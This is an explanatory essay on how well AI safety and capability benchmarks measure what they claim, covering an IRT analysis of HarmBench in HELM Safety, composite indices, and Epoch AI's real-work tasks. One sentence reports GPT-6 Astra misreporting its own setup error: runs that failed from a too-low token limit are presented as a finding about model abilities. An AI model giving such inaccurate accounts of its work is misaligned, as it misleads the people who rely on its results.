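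Four of HELM Safety's five datasets contain requests that a model ought to refuse. In an analysis of 81 models' results on version 1.17.0, the average pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful requests in XSTest were between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every item. These three datasets could still separate weaker models, but they can't support fine comparisons among the 81.

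Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, varied enough to analyse. Two LLM judges grade each reply on a five-point scale, and HELM converts the grades to scores from 0 to 1 and averages them. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks, for an average of exactly 1. This cut-off treats a reply that one judge found slightly flawed the same as full compliance, and the researchers acknowledge that another cut-off might reveal differences that theirs hides.

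After they removed two items, 398 remained:

- 199 "standard" items make a harmful request directly.
- 99 "contextual" items place the request in a longer scenario.
- 100 copyright items ask for protected text, such as song lyrics.

If one tendency to refuse drives all the grades, an IRT model with one ability should predict them about as well as a model with several. The researchers extended the two-parameter model to $d$ abilities:

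$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_{k=1}^{d}a_{jk}(\theta_{ik}-b_{jk})}}$$

Each item $j$ now has a discrimination $a_{jk}$ and a difficulty $b_{jk}$ for each ability $k$. In one version, the program could link any item to any ability. In another, the researchers fixed the links in advance, for instance by assigning one ability to each of the three types of request.

They fitted each version to 80% of the grades and predicted the other 20%, repeating this with five random splits. They measured error by log-loss, the average of $-\ln q$ over the hidden grades, where $q$ is the predicted probability of the actual grade. A lower loss is better. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every reply would give a loss of about 0.63. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) predicted probability of the actual grade.

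| IRT model | Abilities | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two-parameter, links left free | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Two-parameter, by type of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, by subject of the harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The figure of 0.470 is a poor guide to how well a model with one ability can predict. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model but predicted much better, so the extra parameters probably caused problems in fitting. Stewart and colleagues rightly base their main comparison on the best model with one ability, at 0.322. The model with three abilities reached 0.258 and beat it in all five splits. It also had fewer parameters (1,039 against 1,275), so its advantage doesn't come from greater flexibility.

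Assuming seven abilities gave hardly better predictions than assuming three, so the number of abilities is unclear from the data. The researchers claim only that there is more than one.

### How much depends on copyright

Most of the separation seems to come from the copyright items. In the model with three abilities, the abilities for standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while the copyright ability correlated with these two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues plausibly attribute this to memorisation, since whether a language model recites a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text during training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics may pass even if it has no tendency to refuse.

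After the researchers removed the copyright items, a statistical model with separate abilities for standard and contextual requests still predicted results better than one with a single ability. But the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed result by about one percentage point. HarmBench without copyright may still not measure exactly one thing, but it comes close enough that a separate score for the remaining 298 items would be much easier to interpret than the current total.

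An invented pair of models shows what the present total can hide.

| Model | Standard passed (of 199) | Contextual passed (of 99) | Copyright passed (of 100) | Total passed (of 398) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 179 | 89 | 40 | 308 |
| Q | 149 | 74 | 86 | 309 |

Q and P have nearly equal safety scores, 0.776 and 0.774, but they differ in which requests they fail. Q fails 75 of the 298 requests that do not concern copyright, and P fails 30. A reader worried about help with weapons or cybercrime should therefore prefer P, although Q is the better choice for a publisher worried about copyright.

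### Models from different companies

Stewart and colleagues ran another test that took into account which company built each model, information that the table of grades leaves out. If a single tendency to refuse determines the grades, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model whose tendencies are equally strong should be equally likely to pass any given item. If they are not, the item shows **differential item functioning**. The term does not mean that one company's models are safer overall, because the test compares models with equal estimated ability.

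The pool had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. The researchers sorted the models into three bands by ability and compared the two companies' pass rates on each item within each band. With so many items, some gaps would appear by chance, so they simulated 5,000 tables of results in which company made no difference. They flagged an item only if its gap was larger than the largest gap in 95% of those tables.

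Matching the models on one overall ability flagged 13 items for differences between companies, but matching them separately on standard, contextual and copyright requests flagged only one. Relying on the total score alone would therefore have overstated how much companies differ on particular items.

The drop from 13 flags to 1 is consistent with the total mixing several behaviours, but doesn't prove that it does. The researchers warn that the separate abilities are estimated from the same items they are testing. If OpenAI's models really do handle copyright requests differently, the copyright ability will absorb that difference and the flags will vanish, even though the difference is real. The groups are also small, and because one company's models share much of their training, the 32 models provide less evidence than 32 unrelated ones would.

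The same test flagged no items when comparing closed models with open-weight models, even though the closed models averaged 0.776 and the open-weight models averaged 0.507. The score gaps on individual items were consistent with the difference in estimated ability between the two groups.

All of this applies to HarmBench as HELM grades it. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's own classifier. Their result still agrees with that of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who found no single safety ability across eight benchmarks.

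Models score close to the maximum on three sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, so most of the remaining differences in the overall ranking must come from HarmBench, BBQ and the harmless requests in XSTest. HarmBench scores reflect both refusal and memorisation, BBQ accuracy follows reasoning ability, and models score higher on XSTest's harmless requests by being willing to answer. A model could therefore overtake another on the leaderboard through any of these without becoming more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

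### Safety as an index

The best defence of a pooled safety score is that it was never meant to measure a single attribute. Doctors rate newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing. Desai and colleagues mention it as a measure whose parts need not correlate. A baby with a strong pulse and weak breathing doesn't show that the score is invalid. Doctors include both signs because both matter in deciding whether the baby needs help.

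A measure of this kind is a **composite index**. On this view, weak correlations among safety benchmarks do not count against the index and may even be desirable, because a test that ranked models exactly as another did would add little. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes.

The defence removes premise 3, but it changes what the evaluator has to justify. If the total doesn't measure a single attribute, its meaning depends entirely on its parts and their weights, so the evaluator needs a reason for including each part and for the weight it gets.

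Premise 4 still applies to each part of the index. A safety index can reasonably include bias along with refusal, but the bias component has to measure bias. If its scores track reasoning ability instead, the safety score partly measures capability, and readers are not told this.

The weights are harder to justify. If HELM Safety gives each dataset a fifth of the total and copyright items make up a quarter of HarmBench, copyright accounts for about 5% of the ranking. That figure follows from how many items of each kind HarmBench contains and how many datasets Stanford chose. It need not reflect anyone's judgment of how much of the danger from language models comes from reciting lyrics.

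Weights based on harm would require estimates of how often people make each kind of request, how often a model's compliance leads to damage, and how bad the damage is. For P and Q, the comparison is simple enough to do by hand. Let each failure on a standard or contextual item count $w$ times as much as a failure on a copyright item. P's failures then add up to $30w+60$ and Q's to $75w+14$. P is safer if

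$$30w+60<75w+14,\quad\text{or}\quad w>1.02$$

With equal weights, Q ranks ahead of P by one item, but anyone who thinks helping with a crime is even slightly worse than reciting a protected text should rank P first. If helping with a crime counts ten times as much, Q's total harm is 764 and P's is 360.

Few evaluators could defend a precise value of $w$, but they could often defend a range. If the ranking is the same throughout that range, they don't need a precise value. In this case, every value from 2 to 1,000 gives the same ranking. If the order of two models changes within the plausible range, the index can't be used to rank them.

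Even with good weights, an index supports only claims about the total. A model with a higher index isn't necessarily better at refusing requests about weapons. Many safety decisions concern one kind of harm, so the people making them need the separate scores.

A capability index is easier to defend because most of its tests rank the models alike, so most reasonable weights give a similar order. But the agreement weakens near the top of the ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on 164. On an index built only from software engineering benchmarks, Fable leads by 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra's score of 170 in mathematics helps explain its overall lead, but that lead is of little use to someone choosing a model to write software.

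A two-point lead is also unreliable, because reported scores for the same model can differ by that much. *The Epoch Brief* newsletter of October 23 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 166 on the same index, two points more than Lee does.

### Predicting work outside the suite

Another way to justify an index is to show that it predicts something people care about. Psychologists call this **criterion validity**. An employer might keep using an aptitude test that nobody fully understands if applicants with higher scores reliably did better work.

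Epoch AI, which publishes the Capabilities Index, has begun to collect evidence of this kind by giving models tasks from its own staff's work. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. A model's score is the percentage of the requirements for a human employee that its work met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

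Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, but their work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it. The remaining 35% may also be the harder part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own setup. A model has little chance to make that mistake on a test made of separate questions with known answers.

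The index was a good predictor in this round. The two models scored within a few points of each other on it, and they did equally well at the work.

A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two have about the same score on the index, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI #195*. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees. Even the highest score on the index therefore does not indicate that a model can do this organisation's work unaided.

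The index and the work tasks probably test partly different abilities. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. They found models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. Two models could do equally well on the first kind of work, which most benchmarks resemble, but differ on the second.

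The work test is itself a rough measure. It has only 11 tasks, so a few good or bad results can move an average by several points, and the tie at 65% in October may be partly due to chance. The tasks also come from one research organisation, and a law firm or a hospital might get different results.

The index should also be judged on models of widely different ability, not only those at the top. Even if it predicts work quality well across models that range from 120 to 166 points, most of the differences in work quality among models within two points of one another would come from other things, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. Measuring how well the index predicts in general would take index scores and work scores for a few dozen varied models, rather than a single pair.

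Epoch AI's choice of tasks also affects the scores. It removed a simple charting task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but it lowers the average, so 65% understates how much of the original work models can do.

The Remote Labor Index, a larger test of paid work, is a second possible criterion. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, compared with 2.5% for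 the best system when the test came out. The newer models ran with stronger tools, which may account for some of the rise.

These percentages are far below leading models' scores on most question-and-answer benchmarks. A score of 90% on one of those benchmarks therefore does not show that a model can do 90% of a job. The benchmarks may still rank the models correctly, even if they are much too easy.

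For safety, the corresponding criterion would be how often models cause or assist harm in actual use. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks with each other, and Stewart and colleagues studied the items within one, so neither group tested whether models with higher safety scores do less harm after release. A company that keeps records of its users' conversations could check this by estimating the rate of harmful replies for several of its models and comparing the resulting ranking with their HELM Safety scores. It would have to adjust for who uses each model, since a model popular with security researchers will receive more alarming requests than one built into a shopping site.
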